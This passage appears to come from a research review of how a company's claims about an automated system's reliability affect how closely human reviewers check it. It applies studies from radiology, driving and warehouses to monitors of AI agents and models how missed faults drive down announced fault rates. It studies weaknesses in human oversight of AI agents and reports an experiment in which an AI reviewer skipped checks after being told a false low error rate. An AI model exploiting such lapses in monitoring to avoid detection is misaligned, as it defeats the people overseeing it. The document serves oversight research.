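The radiologists' accuracy did not measurably change. Reed and colleagues had expected more misses when the stated rate was low, as Health Imaging's *Radiology* reported at the time, but did not find them. In the 2014 data, the readers who were told 9 and 15 caught 87% of the abnormal images and wrongly called 18% of the normal ones abnormal when they expected 9. When they expected 15, the figures were 92% and 27%. Both pairs give a d′ of about 2.0, so the small difference in detection looks more like a change in how readily they called an image abnormal than harm from a shorter search. The second group caught 93% of the abnormal images both times.

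The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, since each reader had only 15 abnormal images and typically missed one or two. But the search model also predicts this result if experts find most lesions quickly. If κ were 2 seconds, cutting the search from 11.8 seconds to 8.5 would reduce the share of lesions found from 99.7% to 98.6%. The remaining misses would be lesions that the radiologist looked at but didn't recognize, and more time would do little to prevent those. In a long agent transcript, a monitor may need several minutes just to reach the fault, so the X-ray result doesn't show that monitors can cut their reading by a third without harm.

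Other studies with chest X-rays used the patient's history to raise or lower expectations. Littlefair, Brennan and colleagues (2017), in *Does Expectation of Abnormality Affect the Search Pattern of Radiologists*, gave 17 radiologists different clinical information about the same 57 images. The radiologists searched longer when the information suggested that lesions were common. They also spent less time looking at the lesions they correctly identified when it suggested that lesions were rare.

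In *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall* (Littlefair and Mello-Thoms, 2016), 33 radiologists read the same 47 images with different labels. They raised more false alarms when they believed the patients had previously had cancer than when they believed they were visa applicants. No other measure changed significantly. The visa applicant label is perhaps the closest of these labels to a company's description of its AI's output as safe, and it did not lead the radiologists to miss significantly more lesions.

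Laboratory searchers do sometimes miss more targets when they search for less time. Tai and colleagues cite work in which a small change of wording, between "0, 1, or 2 targets" and "1 or 2 targets", shortened searches and lowered both hits and false alarms, as would happen if searchers skipped part of each display.

### When people cannot look for less time, or do not

A company could fix the time per item so that a reassuring claim can't shorten it. Fanshawe, Phillips and colleagues (2016) studied reviewers in this position in *Do prevalence expectations affect patterns of visual search and decision-making*. Thirteen trainee radiologists watched 30-second videos from CT colonography, which turns a scan of the bowel into a simulated flight through it, and clicked a mouse whenever they saw a likely polyp. The videos ran at a fixed speed, and the trainees could not pause or rewind.

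The trainees saw the same ten videos three times in shuffled order, without knowing that the videos were repeated. Half contained a polyp. Before each round, the researchers said that the videos came from a population in which 20%, 50% or 80% of cases were abnormal. The trainees' eyes reached a polyp about half a second after it appeared, whichever rate they had been told. When no polyp was visible, their gaze was about equally active in all three rounds.

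The trainees found 71% of the polyps when they expected a rate of 20%, 86% at 50% and 75% at 80%. The difference between 20% and 50% was statistically significant, but Fanshawe and colleagues advise caution. That difference was one of many comparisons, nearly all the variation came from two of the five videos with polyps, and an effect of expectation would not explain why detection fell again at 80%. The results are consistent with the idea that a stated rate affects detection largely by shortening the search, but they do not show that a fixed pace protects reviewers, because no group could set its own pace.

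People can also keep looking at an item but take in less. In *Lean Back or Lean In?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), people inspected images of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and the others received boards that a robot had already inspected and marked. The robot missed five defects but was otherwise reliable. People who worked alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, while those who worked after the robot found 3.3.

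Yet both groups inspected almost the whole surface of the boards, took their time and rated their own effort as high. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the people who followed the robot looked at the same places with less attention. These participants had also seen the robot mark many defects correctly, so they may have relaxed because of that experience as well as because they knew it had checked the boards. A company that logs only which transcripts its monitors open and how long they spend reading would not detect this kind of lapse.

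### An AI reviewer that did the arithmetic

Lijo tested the search model's main prediction on Claude Sonnet 5.5, a language model made by Anthropic. Claude reviewed short AI-written financial briefs, each with nine figures about three companies. Lijo had planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs. Claude could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered the whole brief. In its instructions, a lookup counted as 3 minutes and an error that reached the client counted as 10 hours lost. A full check therefore took 27 minutes and was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs were wrong.

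In the main comparison, 12 of 40 briefs (30%) were wrong. When the instructions gave the true rate, the AI reviewer looked something up for every brief and let no errors through. When they gave a false rate of 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of the 40 reviews, and nine of the 12 errors reached the client. Based on the time values in the instructions, the false rate saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but led to 135 minutes of lost time later.

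The false figure changed how much the AI reviewer looked up, but apparently not how it judged what it saw. The only errors it failed to correct were in briefs where it had not looked up a line that exposed the error.

Lijo also ran a version that gave the 3% figure along with an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, the AI reviewer noted that the figure was unverified and then checked nothing. Seven of the 12 errors passed review. The instruction may have made so little difference because it gave no other figure to replace the 3%.

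The AI reviewer was arguably following its instructions, because 3% is below the break-even rate of 4.5%. In a separate set of 120 reviews where the stated rates were true, it nearly always checked either everything or nothing. At 2%, it looked up nothing in three quarters of the reviews, and at 10% or more it checked every line. So understating the 30% rate as 10% would probably have done no harm. Understating a 6% rate as 3% could have stopped most of the checking, even though 3% is much closer to the true rate. For a reviewer like this, the size of the misstatement matters less than whether the true and stated rates are on opposite sides of the break-even rate.

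The experiment tests one AI model whose instructions stated explicit costs, and Lijo says that it shows nothing directly about people. Human monitors are seldom told the cost of each minute they spend and each fault they miss, and they may keep reading out of duty or fear of blame. The experiment is more informative about companies that use one AI system to check another and put the checked system's track record in the checker's prompt.

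### When the AI is confident about a single item

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, measured human effort when an AI's confidence varied from item to item. They paid 1,501 people online to judge whether statements were true. Participants saw an AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, and they could search the web before answering. The estimates were *calibrated*, meaning that about 90% of the statements with an estimate of 90% were true.

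Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when it rated it 50% likely. They also clicked the search link less often and reported using fewer outside sources. These estimates were accurate, unlike the false rates in the earlier experiments, so it was mostly sensible to spend less time on the statements rated certain and leave more for the doubtful ones. Reviewers can't tell which items are doubtful from a claim about the whole system, such as "under 1% errors", so they may cut their effort on those as well.

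In a later stage, Agarwal and colleagues compared statements shown with an AI estimate to statements for which participants knew only the overall share that were true. The estimates reduced effort by roughly a tenth. Participants spent about 7 seconds less on statements the AI rated above 75% and about 1 second less on those it rated between 25% and 75%.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the reduced effort had little effect on how often participants would have been right if they had relied only on what they found out themselves. Across all statements, it lowered this rate by 0.1 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. For statements the AI rated below 25%, it lowered the rate by 2.7 points. These estimates depend on a statistical model of how people combine their own evidence with the AI's, because the researchers could not directly observe a participant's private opinion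 once the AI's estimate was on the screen.

Although participants put in less effort, they didn't simply defer to the AI. When it was confident, they were less accurate than if they had just copied its answer. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to participants' overconfidence in what they had found out themselves. Of the statements participants rated as certainly true, 16% were false. If monitors behave the same way, those who skim a transcript after a reassuring memo may be too sure of their conclusions. Asking how confident they are would then reveal little about whether they had read enough.

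## Experiments that change only what people are told about a system

Several experiments give all participants the same automated system and vary only the description that comes with it. This is closer to the case of a company's reassuring memo about a system than the study by Reed and colleagues, which gave radiologists figures about the patients.

In nearly all of these experiments, the description changed what people believed about the system, but it less often changed how much they checked the system's work. Only two, one in air traffic control and one in driving, found a clear effect on whether people dealt with a failure in time, and the driving experiment changed more than the description.

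### One failure in a simulated control room

Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, had people manage simulated air traffic. Some had software that detected and resolved conflicts, which are pairs of aircraft on course to pass too close to each other. The software missed one conflict.

Instructions about the software's reliability led some participants to expect it to stay constant and others to expect it to vary. The failure came when participants expected reliability to be either high or low. Until then the software had made no mistakes, so participants could not have learned from experience whether the instructions were right.

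Participants were better at detecting the failure when they expected low reliability. They trusted the software more when they expected high reliability, and their trust grew as time passed without a failure.

This is the best evidence that words alone can affect whether people catch a fault. The situation also resembles a monitor's, who may read hundreds of transcripts without faults before a serious one appears. But a difference in results between the high-expectation and low-expectation conditions doesn't show whether the reassurance dulled people's attention or the warning sharpened it. Some of the instructions also told participants when to be careful, which a claim like "under 1% errors" doesn't do. Those instructions were closer to a note to monitors that the coding agent handles documentation well and database changes badly.

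In this experiment, the software reduced participants' reported workload, but they felt less engaged and did no better at the tasks they still performed by hand. This suggests that reviewers who trust a system may not put the effort they save into other work, even if their company hopes they will.

Experiments with a single failure need many participants, because each person either catches it or doesn't. If 50% of people caught the failure after one briefing and 70% after another, a researcher would need about 93 people per group to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, another air traffic control experiment, was large enough, with 102 students in each of two groups. Many studies of briefings are much smaller.

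### Drivers who heard that a takeover was unlikely

In 2018 Moritz Körber, Eva Baseler and Klaus Bengler published an experiment with 40 people in a driving simulator. The simulated car drove itself along a motorway for 17 minutes, but the driver sometimes had to take over. Between takeovers, participants had another task to do. One group received an introduction designed to raise trust in the car, and the other received one designed to lower it.

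*Driver Research*, an article by the training-simulator maker FAAC, describes the two introductions. Both groups watched the same video about automated driving, except that the low-trust group's version ended with an extra scene in which a driver took over in an undramatic situation. The low-trust group read that a takeover was possible at any time, while the high-trust group read that it was possible but unlikely. Each person then took a practice drive of about two minutes, in which the high-trust group practised taking over on an empty road and the low-trust group had to take over at short notice to avoid a broken-down vehicle.

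In the main drive, the high-trust group looked less at the road and the instruments and more at the other task than the low-trust group did. When an obstacle forced them to take control, they did so an average of 1,154 milliseconds later. A car travelling at 120 km/h covers about 38 metres in that time. Six people in the high-trust group hit the obstacle, and nobody in the low-trust group did.

With 20 people in each group, a split as uneven as six collisions to none would arise by chance about one time in fifty. The size of the effect is much less certain. The true collision rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 52% in the group with six collisions, and up to about 16% in the group with none.

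It is also unclear how much of the effect came from what the drivers were told. The low-trust group had practised an emergency takeover shortly before they needed to perform one, which could have made them faster even if it didn't change their trust. A third group, given both the reassuring text and the emergency practice, would have helped to separate the effect of the text from that of the practice. The difference in where people looked is easier to attribute to trust, since practice at grabbing the wheel doesn't obviously make someone watch the road. But the low-trust group had also seen in the practice drive that emergencies happen, so their lower trust may have come partly from experience.

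According to FAAC, the car warned drivers before the collisions. The experiment therefore measured how well people responded to an alarm. A reviewer who skims past a deleted test gets no alarm, so a similar loss of attention could do more harm in a review queue.

### One car with two names

Singer and Jenness (2020) used a real car on a motorway for their study, *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*. Ninety people learned to use a system that controls a car's speed and lane position but needs an attentive driver at all times. Half knew it as "AutonoDrive", and their materials emphasized what it could do and how much work it saved. The other half knew it as "DriveAssist", and their materials emphasized its limits and the driver's responsibility. Both sets of materials contained the same basic safety information.

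The AutonoDrive group had more confidence in the system, including in ways that could lead a driver to rely on it too much. They were also more likely to say they would do distracting or risky things while using it. Yet nearly everyone in both groups understood that they had to pay continuous attention. The name AutonoDrive seems to have made breaking that rule look less dangerous. A company that asks its monitors whether they know they must read every transcript would probably miss this kind of change.

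The differences in what participants believed often persisted after they had driven for about 35 minutes. In some cases, they became more confident that the system could handle situations that were beyond it. An uneventful drive can easily have this effect, because the driver sees the system work well and never meets a situation in which it would fail.

The driving differences that Singer and Jenness report in their summary depended on how participants had been trained, not on the system's name. Participants had read a printed guide, watched a video, or gone out on the road with a researcher who demonstrated the system. The last group kept their hands off the wheel and their feet away from the pedals for longest, and were the least likely to respond promptly when the system unexpectedly returned control. Perhaps watching a researcher use the system calmly reassured them more than the branding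 did. But they had also seen more of the system in action, so the effect may owe as much to familiarity as to the researcher's apparent confidence.

Singer and Jenness also cite a survey in which people were more likely to consider non-driving tasks safe with a system called "Autopilot" than with similar systems under other names. So there is good evidence that a name affects what people believe a car can do, but much weaker evidence that it affects how they drive.

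### A false figure that barely affected use

The main contrary result comes from Barg-Walkow and Rogers's *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*. Their participants did two tasks at once with the help of automation that was right 75% of the time. One group heard that it was 90% reliable, another heard the true figure, and a third heard 60%. One experiment lasted two days and a second lasted four.

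At first, participants believed what they were told about the automation's reliability. After the first day, participants told 90% no longer overestimated its reliability, but those told 60% underestimated it until the end of each experiment. The groups still used the automation in much the same way. Barg-Walkow and Rogers concluded that incorrect statements about reliability do not appear to affect use.

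They measured use as both *compliance*, which means acting when the automation raises an alarm, and *reliance*, which means taking no action when it doesn't. A reviewer who accepts a "no issue found" result is relying on the software in this sense.

The result deserves considerable weight because the claim was a plain number, as company claims often are, and because the experiments lasted days instead of minutes. But the automation failed a quarter of the time, unlike most systems that a company would describe as safe. *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that people stop finding automation acceptable somewhere between 70% and 80% reliability. Everyone in the Barg-Walkow and Rogers experiments used a system near that limit, so they may all have monitored it regardless of what they had been told.

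Li and colleagues tested a subtler change of wording. Thirty people, 28 of them students, sat in a simulated self-driving car as it approached a foggy junction. The car reported whether it had detected an obstacle and suggested braking or driving on, and participants had about seven seconds to decide. Before each trial, they read a description of the car's reliability worded either positively or negatively, just as "right 75% of the time" and "wrong 25% of the time" describe the same system. The main findings concern the car's actual reliability and the kind of error it made, with no effect of the wording among them.

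This is weak evidence that reassurance is harmless. Each participant read both kinds of description over 16 trials and could have noticed that they meant the same thing, and only ten people experienced each level of reliability. The result suggests that a company would gain little by changing "1% errors" to "99% accurate", but it has no bearing on what happens when the figure is wrong.

### A proven product and an untested prototype

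In *Understanding Technology Acceptance*, Mayer, Rogers and Fisk (2009) used longer descriptions that read more like company literature. They worked on a project for Deere & Company, the tractor manufacturer, which wanted to know how to introduce new technology to its customers.

In the first study, 53 students said how often they expected automated systems in general to work as intended, and their answers averaged 89%. They then read either a favourable or an unfavourable description of a warehouse system. Those who read the favourable one expected the system to work 95% of the time, compared with 72% for those who read the unfavourable one.

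The unfavourable description lowered expectations by about 16 percentage points, while the favourable one raised them by only about 5. People who already expect a machine to work nine times out of ten can't raise their expectations much. Many of these students were thinking of familiar devices such as cash machines, and people may expect less of an AI agent. Still, reviewers may already have expectations of a system even if the company says nothing about it, and a warning may change those expectations more than a reassurance would.

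The second study measured how often people checked the field for themselves. Participants steered a simulated tractor while a system warned them of obstacles, and they could press a key to look at the field. In half an hour, people who had read that the system was a proven product looked about 2 times on average, and those who had read that it was a prototype looked about 31 times.

The difference is striking, but it comes from only ten people, five in each group. The study began with 21 participants, including a third group with different instructions. The simulator malfunctioned for seven participants, and the researchers excluded two more who checked far more often than the rest. One of those two had read the favourable description, so at least one person reacted to it in the opposite way from the others.

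The third study was much larger, with 60 younger and 60 older adults. They ran a simulated warehouse in which a system announced when each truck was full. Participants could look inside the truck to check, but had to stop matching packages to a delivery list while they did. The group given the favourable description was told that the system was the latest product of a company with decades of experience and would "perform at a high level with no performance errors". The group given the unfavourable description was told that it was an untested prototype from a young company and that some errors were expected. Both groups used the same system, which was right 90% of the time for the first hour.

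In the first 20 minutes, younger adults who had read the favourable description depended on the system instead of checking for themselves 58% of the time, compared with 41% for those who had read the unfavourable one. When the system was silent, the figures were 46% and 26%, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Older adults depended on the system more than younger ones whichever description they had read, and their rates for the two descriptions differed by only about 5 percentage points, which was not significant.

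The third group in this study read that the system was very reliable but could make errors, and learned the difference between a miss and a false alarm. Their expectations of the system's performance were about as high as those of the group that had read the favourable description. Yet the younger adults among them depended on it only 35% of the time, slightly less than those who had read about the prototype. Mayer and colleagues suggest that knowing how a system can fail makes people better at recognizing its errors. They treat the resulting caution as a possible problem for a manufacturer that wants customers to use its equipment, but a company that wants its reviewers to find faults might welcome it.

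These results concern how much people checked, and higher dependence on the system does not necessarily mean that they missed more of its errors. The results do show that people can think highly of a system and still check it carefully, so a questionnaire about trust would be a poor substitute for watching what reviewers do.

### Why the results differ

One possible explanation is how many failures participants met. A false description may matter most when people see little that contradicts it.

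| Experiment | Failures or emergencies each person met | Effect of the description on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Bowden and colleagues | One | Better detection after a warning of low reliability |
| Körber and colleagues | One emergency in the main drive | Slower takeover and more collisions after reassurance |
| Mayer and colleagues, younger adults, first 20 minutes | About 4 in 40 truck loadings | 17.5 points more dependence after the favourable description |
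| Barg-Walkow and Rogers | About a quarter of events | Few differences |

The pattern is suggestive, but it rests on four experiments that also differ in their tasks, descriptions and measures. A fifth experiment does not fit the pattern. Mayer and colleagues describe a 2007 study by Madhavan and Wiegmann in which people used an automated aid to search X-ray images of luggage for hidden weapons. Some were told that the aid was an "expert" and others that it was a "novice". When the aid was right 90% of the time, the label made no difference. When it was right only 70% of the time, people at first followed the "expert" more, then followed it less as they saw its mistakes.

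The label did not matter more with the better aid, as it should have if frequent failures alone cancelled the effect of a description. Mayer and colleagues suggest that the luggage task was simple enough for people to notice how good the 90% aid was. In their own warehouse task, people were too busy to judge the system, so they relied on what they had read. On this explanation, a description's effect depends on how much participants can learn about the system while doing the task, and the number of failures is only part of that. Monitors of AI agents are often busy and seldom hear about the faults they missed, so a company's description could influence them for longer than it influenced the luggage screeners.

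The studies also differ in what they measure, and some measure only whether people like and accept a system. Kocielnik et al. (2019) tested ways of setting expectations for an imperfect AI scheduling assistant, including a statement of its accuracy, and found that these techniques preserved users' satisfaction and acceptance. They also found that people considered a version that avoided false positives less accurate, on average, than one that avoided false negatives, although the two were equally accurate overall. So people can misjudge a system's accuracy even after using it, and a technique that keeps them satisfied may not help them find its mistakes.

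Even if the groups in the Barg-Walkow and Rogers experiments used the automation equally, they could have differed in how well they noticed its errors. In the circuit-board experiment described earlier, people who followed a robot looked at nearly all of each board and still found fewer defects.

But studies that measure errors directly do not always find an effect. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* told some participants that the automation was highly reliable and others that it was only reasonably reliable. Its actual reliability also differed, at 90% and 65%, so the study did not isolate the effect of the description. Participants trusted the more reliable version more and decided faster when they used it. Yet they rejected wrong advice equally often with both versions, even though the briefing and their experience both encouraged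 them to rely more on the more reliable one.

Small samples also account for some of the disagreement, as in the warehouse study. Mayer and colleagues conclude that the effect of the descriptions had disappeared by the second 20-minute block. In the first block, younger adults who had read the favourable description complied with the system's announcements 15.8 percentage points more often than those who had read the unfavourable one, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The gap was still 15.5 points in the second block, but the test comparing all three groups was no longer significant. In the third block, the gap was 10.5 points.

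With 20 people in each group and so much variation between them, a gap in the second block had to be about 18 points to be statistically significant. These figures fit both an effect that disappeared and one that lasted at nearly full strength for another 20 minutes. The same caution applies to the "few differences" that Barg-Walkow and Rogers found, since a modest effect on use could be hard to detect.

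Finally, the descriptions differed. Barg-Walkow and Rogers gave people a number, Mayer and colleagues gave them a company history and a record of testing, and Bowden and colleagues told them when to expect trouble. A number may affect behaviour less because people don't know what to do with it. A monitor can draw a practical conclusion at once from hearing that nobody has tested a system, but must still work out how often to check one described as 90% reliable. No experiment has compared these kinds of description directly, so this remains a guess. A number alone can sometimes change behaviour, though, as it did for the radiologists who searched for longer when they expected more abnormal X-rays.

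Telling people a system's true reliability seems to help. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* reviews earlier experiments in which operators who knew how reliable a system was relied on it more appropriately than operators who didn't. Operators who didn't know tended to develop unrealistic expectations. This fits the high starting expectations of the students in the first study by Mayer and colleagues, and suggests that telling reviewers nothing about a system is a poor way to keep them alert.

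### From students and drivers to paid reviewers

Most of these participants were students or volunteers who spent an hour or two on an unfamiliar task. In the warehouse study, the younger adults received course credit and the older ones received $30. Li and colleagues gave their participants a €10 shopping voucher. Such participants have no professional standards to rely on and know little about how the system tends to fail, so a description of the system could influence them more than it would an experienced monitor. The radiologists in the X-ray experiments showed no measurable change in accuracy.

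Newly hired labelers resemble these participants more closely. They also know little about an unfamiliar system beyond the company's description, and they may grade thousands of outputs before forming their own opinion of the system.

Drivers have a stronger personal reason to be careful than most reviewers do. A driver who trusts the system too much could be hurt, while a reviewer who misses a leaked password may never find out. Collisions in the simulator studies had no consequences for the driver, but the car study by Singer and Jenness took place on a public motorway, where participants could have been injured. They still reported more confidence when the system had the more flattering name, which makes it harder to argue that people believe such claims only when they face no risk.

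The experiments also usually gave people a second task. Participants in the warehouse had packages to match, and drivers in the simulator had something besides the road to look at. Trusting the automation let them turn their attention to that task immediately. A monitor who only reads transcripts has less to gain from trusting the agent, unless they have a quota. At 30 transcripts an hour, the next transcript competes for attention much as the packages did. The laboratory results are therefore likely to apply best to reviewers who work under time pressure or have other duties.

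The failures in these experiments were also easy to recognize. Anyone who looked could see whether the truck was full or an obstacle was in the road, so the experiments mainly show whether a briefing affects how often people look. A monitor can read every line of a transcript and still fail to understand that a change to a configuration file has disabled a security check. The experiments provide little evidence on whether reassurance makes people worse at judging such subtle faults.

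The experiments also didn't reproduce the relationship between a reviewer and an employer. Participants heard about the system from a researcher, and had no particular reason to doubt the description or fear contradicting it. Employees may discount a company's praise of its own product because they know the company wants to sell it. They may also take the praise as a hint that management wants fewer flags, and raise fewer even if they don't believe it. An experiment could separate these reactions by giving reviewers the same false figure from their manager, an outside auditor or a researcher, then comparing what they believe and how many known faults they flag.

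## Whether experience corrects a false claim of safety

Reviewers can compare an agent's claimed fault rate with the faults they find, but they mistake each fault they miss for a sound transcript. If the claimed rate is 0.5% and one transcript in 20 is faulty, a reviewer who saw every fault should notice the discrepancy within a day or two. People do revise their beliefs when they see every failure.

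### Learning from one failure at a time

In 2022 Hutchinson and colleagues published experiments in which students classified ships on a map with the help of an automated adviser. After each ship, the screen showed the correct answer alongside the student's and the adviser's. The student then estimated the chance that the adviser's next answer would be right. In one experiment, for the first 40 ships, the adviser was right 90% of the time for some students and 60% for others. For the remaining 80, it was right 75% of the time for everyone, and nobody told the students about the change.

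On average, the students' estimates moved towards the new rate, but they lagged behind and had not fully reached it by the end. Recent results strongly affected the estimates. The conditions were close to ideal for learning, since the automation failed often and students found out at once. Frequent failures may also explain why people in the Barg-Walkow and Rogers experiments soon stopped overestimating the automation.

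A simple formula called the delta rule describes this kind of learning. After each item, the estimate moves a fixed fraction of the way towards what just happened:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

For a monitor, the outcome is 1 if the transcript looks faulty and 0 if it looks sound, and α (alpha) sets the speed of learning. Suppose a monitor starts with the company's figure of 0.5% and α is 0.02. Finding one fault raises the estimate to about 2.5%. The estimate then halves after 35 sound transcripts and falls to 0.3% after 100. So if faults turn up about once in a hundred transcripts, the monitor will usually have stopped expecting one by the time the next arrives.

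Over many transcripts, a monitor's estimate of the fault rate stays near the share of transcripts they recognize as faulty. If 5% of transcripts are faulty and the monitor catches 53% of those, that share is about 2.6%, ignoring false alarms. Reading more transcripts in the same way won't bring the estimate closer to 5%.

When failures are rare, experience also gives a monitor little evidence that a claimed fault rate is wrong. Suppose the company claims a rate of 0.1% and the true rate is 0.5%. A monitor who never misses a fault still has a 37% chance of finding none in 200 transcripts, which take about 17 hours to review at 12 an hour. If the claim were true, the chance would be 82%. Finding no faults should therefore make the monitor slightly more confident in the claim, even though the true rate is five times the claimed one.

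### What feedback teaches reviewers to do

The skin-lesion study in *How one block of trials influences the next* tested how long such lessons last. Through a phone app, 803 people made more than 300,000 decisions about whether a picture showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The pictures came in blocks of 80, and melanomas made up either 20% or 50% of each block. In only some blocks, the app showed people after each answer whether they were right.

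After a block with full feedback, people's threshold for calling a lesion cancerous in the next block was higher if the first block had few melanomas and lower if it had many. Their ability to tell cancerous lesions from noncancerous ones hardly changed. The shift in threshold was as large in the second half of the next block as in the first, and it showed no sign of fading when people waited hours or days between blocks. Blocks without feedback had no reliable effect on the next one.

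The study suggests that when targets are rare, most of the errors people hear about are false alarms, so they learn to flag less. Such feedback can mislead. The monitor in the earlier example who treated a miss as 20 times worse than a false alarm knew the true fault rate and set the best possible threshold, which produced 1,040 false alarms and 51 misses. Full feedback would therefore report about 20 false alarms for every miss, and a monitor who tried to balance the two would raise a threshold that was already right.

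In a working queue, escalation staff can tell a monitor that a flagged transcript was fine, but usually nobody opens the transcripts the monitor passed. *How one block of trials influences the next* points out that airport screeners probably get no feedback when they miss a weapon, either. The article also describes a memory experiment in which Han and Dobbins falsely told people that some of their misses were correct. Those people became more reluctant to report a target. Silence after a miss may have a similar effect if monitors take it to mean that they were right.

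The shifts in the skin-lesion study were small to moderate, and almost none of the participants were dermatologists. The result for blocks without feedback could mean that monitors don't learn to relax when a queue gives no feedback, but it could also mean that they keep a threshold they learned in training or from a company's false figure.

### Physicians and a failing AI

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (*npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested whether people notice a system getting worse when they aren't told the correct answers. In their trial, 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. All of them read beforehand that the AI had reached 96% accuracy in validation. In fact, the researchers had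 scripted its recommendations to be right for 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that, and none of the last ten.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so they accepted the AI's wrong answer 42% of the time. Afterwards, six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed some.

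Half of the participants had to classify each sound before seeing the AI's answer, and could then revise. Designers use this technique, called cognitive forcing, to stop people from simply adopting a machine's suggestion. It did not help here. In the last block, the final answers of participants who judged first were 52% correct, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Their unaided answers had been more accurate than 52% and did not get significantly worse during the trial, so they must have given up some correct diagnoses after seeing the AI disagree.

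The physicians' confidence in their unaided answers still fell. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the 96% figure may have led physicians to question their own judgement instead of the AI. The trial can't confirm this because everyone saw the same figure. A comparison group shown "60%", or no figure, would have shown how much the claim mattered.

The decline was also harder to notice than one would expect from the numbers. Without the correct answers, a physician can see only how often they and the AI disagree. Suppose a physician working alone is right 80% of the time and makes mistakes independently of the AI. They would disagree with a 96% accurate AI on about 2.2 sounds in ten, mostly because of the physician's own errors. If the AI's accuracy dropped to 60%, they would disagree on about 4.4. But even with the 96% accurate AI, four or more disagreements in ten would occur about one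 time in six, so a modest physician could easily attribute them to their own mistakes. In the last block, they would disagree on eight in ten, too many to explain that way.

A real malfunction might be intermittent or subtler than this one, and physicians would usually have other information about the patient. In the last block, the researchers also mismatched the sound and its on-screen picture as an extra clue, so it is unclear how much of that block's result came from the wrong recommendations alone.

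People can change how much they rely on a system when its reliability changes, even if their stated trust in it stays the same. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, analyzed data from 80 people who judged whether images contained more blue or more orange squares. Participants answered, saw an automated recommendation and could then switch. Over 300 images, the automation's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Trust ratings did not change significantly in either group. But the groups diverged in how often they switched to the automation's answer. Switching rose slightly in one group and fell slightly in the other, though neither trend was statistically significant by itself. Holland and colleagues suspect that feedback on their own performance would have helped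 participants adjust.

Feedback does not always help, however. *Врачи продолжали доверять ошибочным подсказкам искусственного интеллекта вопреки данным о выздоровлении* (Хусаинов, 2026), an article on a Russian medical news site, describes two online experiments that Viñas, Blanco and Matute ran with a total of 223 physicians. The physicians imagined treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. An AI labelled each fictional patient as more or less sensitive to the drug, and after each decision the physicians learned whether the patient had recovered. They often followed the AI's labels even when the outcomes contradicted them. In one of the experiments, they failed to recognize that the drug had no effect.

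Experience may fail to correct a false claim about a treatment partly because patients can get better without it, so recovery is ambiguous evidence. Much of the feedback in AI review is ambiguous in the same way. If a monitor passes a transcript in which the agent disabled a security check, and nobody attacks the system that month, the absence of an attack is weak evidence that the monitor was right.

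Experience may be more useful when people can see how a system did on cases like the one in front of them. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) discusses a study of 272 people that compared five ways of communicating an AI's performance. Showing how the AI did on similar past cases improved people's decisions, especially when it was confident but wrong, while stating its overall accuracy did not. A company can provide this information only if it knows the right answers for the past cases. If it relies on its own reviewers' verdicts, it will count every fault they missed as a success.

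### How missed faults become evidence of safety

Those records can also affect the company's next claim. Suppose management announces the fault rate that its monitors found after each round of review, and the monitors use that rate in the formula for the best threshold in the next round. The table shows the results when the first announced rate is the true one, 5%. Each round has 10,000 transcripts, 500 of them faulty. The monitors have a d′ of 2.5 and treat a miss and a false alarm as equally bad.

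| Round | Fault rate the monitors believe | Catch rate | Faults found (of 500) | Rate announced afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00% | 53% | 264 | 2.64% |
| 2 | 2.64% | 42% | 212 | 2.12% |
| 3 | 2.12% | 39% | 194 | 1.94% |
| 4 | 1.94% | 38% | 188 | 1.88% |
| Much later | 1.83% | 37% | 183 | 1.83% |

The agent never changes, and management announces only an honest count of what its monitors found. But the announced rate falls by almost two thirds, and the monitors end up missing 317 faults a round instead of 236. The share of their flags that are correct rises from 79% to 90%, which again makes the monitors look better.

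This is an illustration, not a forecast for any real company, and it depends on several assumptions:

- Monitors fully believe the latest announcement, ignore what they saw in earlier rounds and move their thresholds as far as the formula says. Real people usually move less.
- Their d′ and the effort they spend on each transcript stay the same.
- The agent's true fault rate stays at 5%.
- Escalation staff recognize every false alarm and leave it out of the count. If management counted every flag as a fault, the loop would stop at about 2.3%.
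- Nobody discovers the missed faults in some other way, and management does not adjust its figure for them.

The last assumption matters most. If management knew that its monitors had caught 53% of the faults in the first round, it could divide 2.64% by 0.53 and recover the true rate of 5%. Management can't learn the catch rate by counting flags, but could estimate it with planted faults.

The decline stops at 1.83% because monitors who believe that figure find faults at that rate. The company's claim then matches its reviewers' experience, so a manager who compared the two would conclude that the claim was accurate.

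An announced rate that starts too low ends up at the same value. If the company first announces 0.5%, its monitors find faults in 0.96% of transcripts, and after four rounds the announced rate has risen to 1.7%. In this example, experience corrects the claim only about a third of the way to the true rate.

The result depends heavily on how monitors weigh misses against false alarms. If they treat a miss as 20 times worse, they flag readily enough to catch 89% of faults, and the loop stops with the announced rate near 4.4%, close to the true rate.

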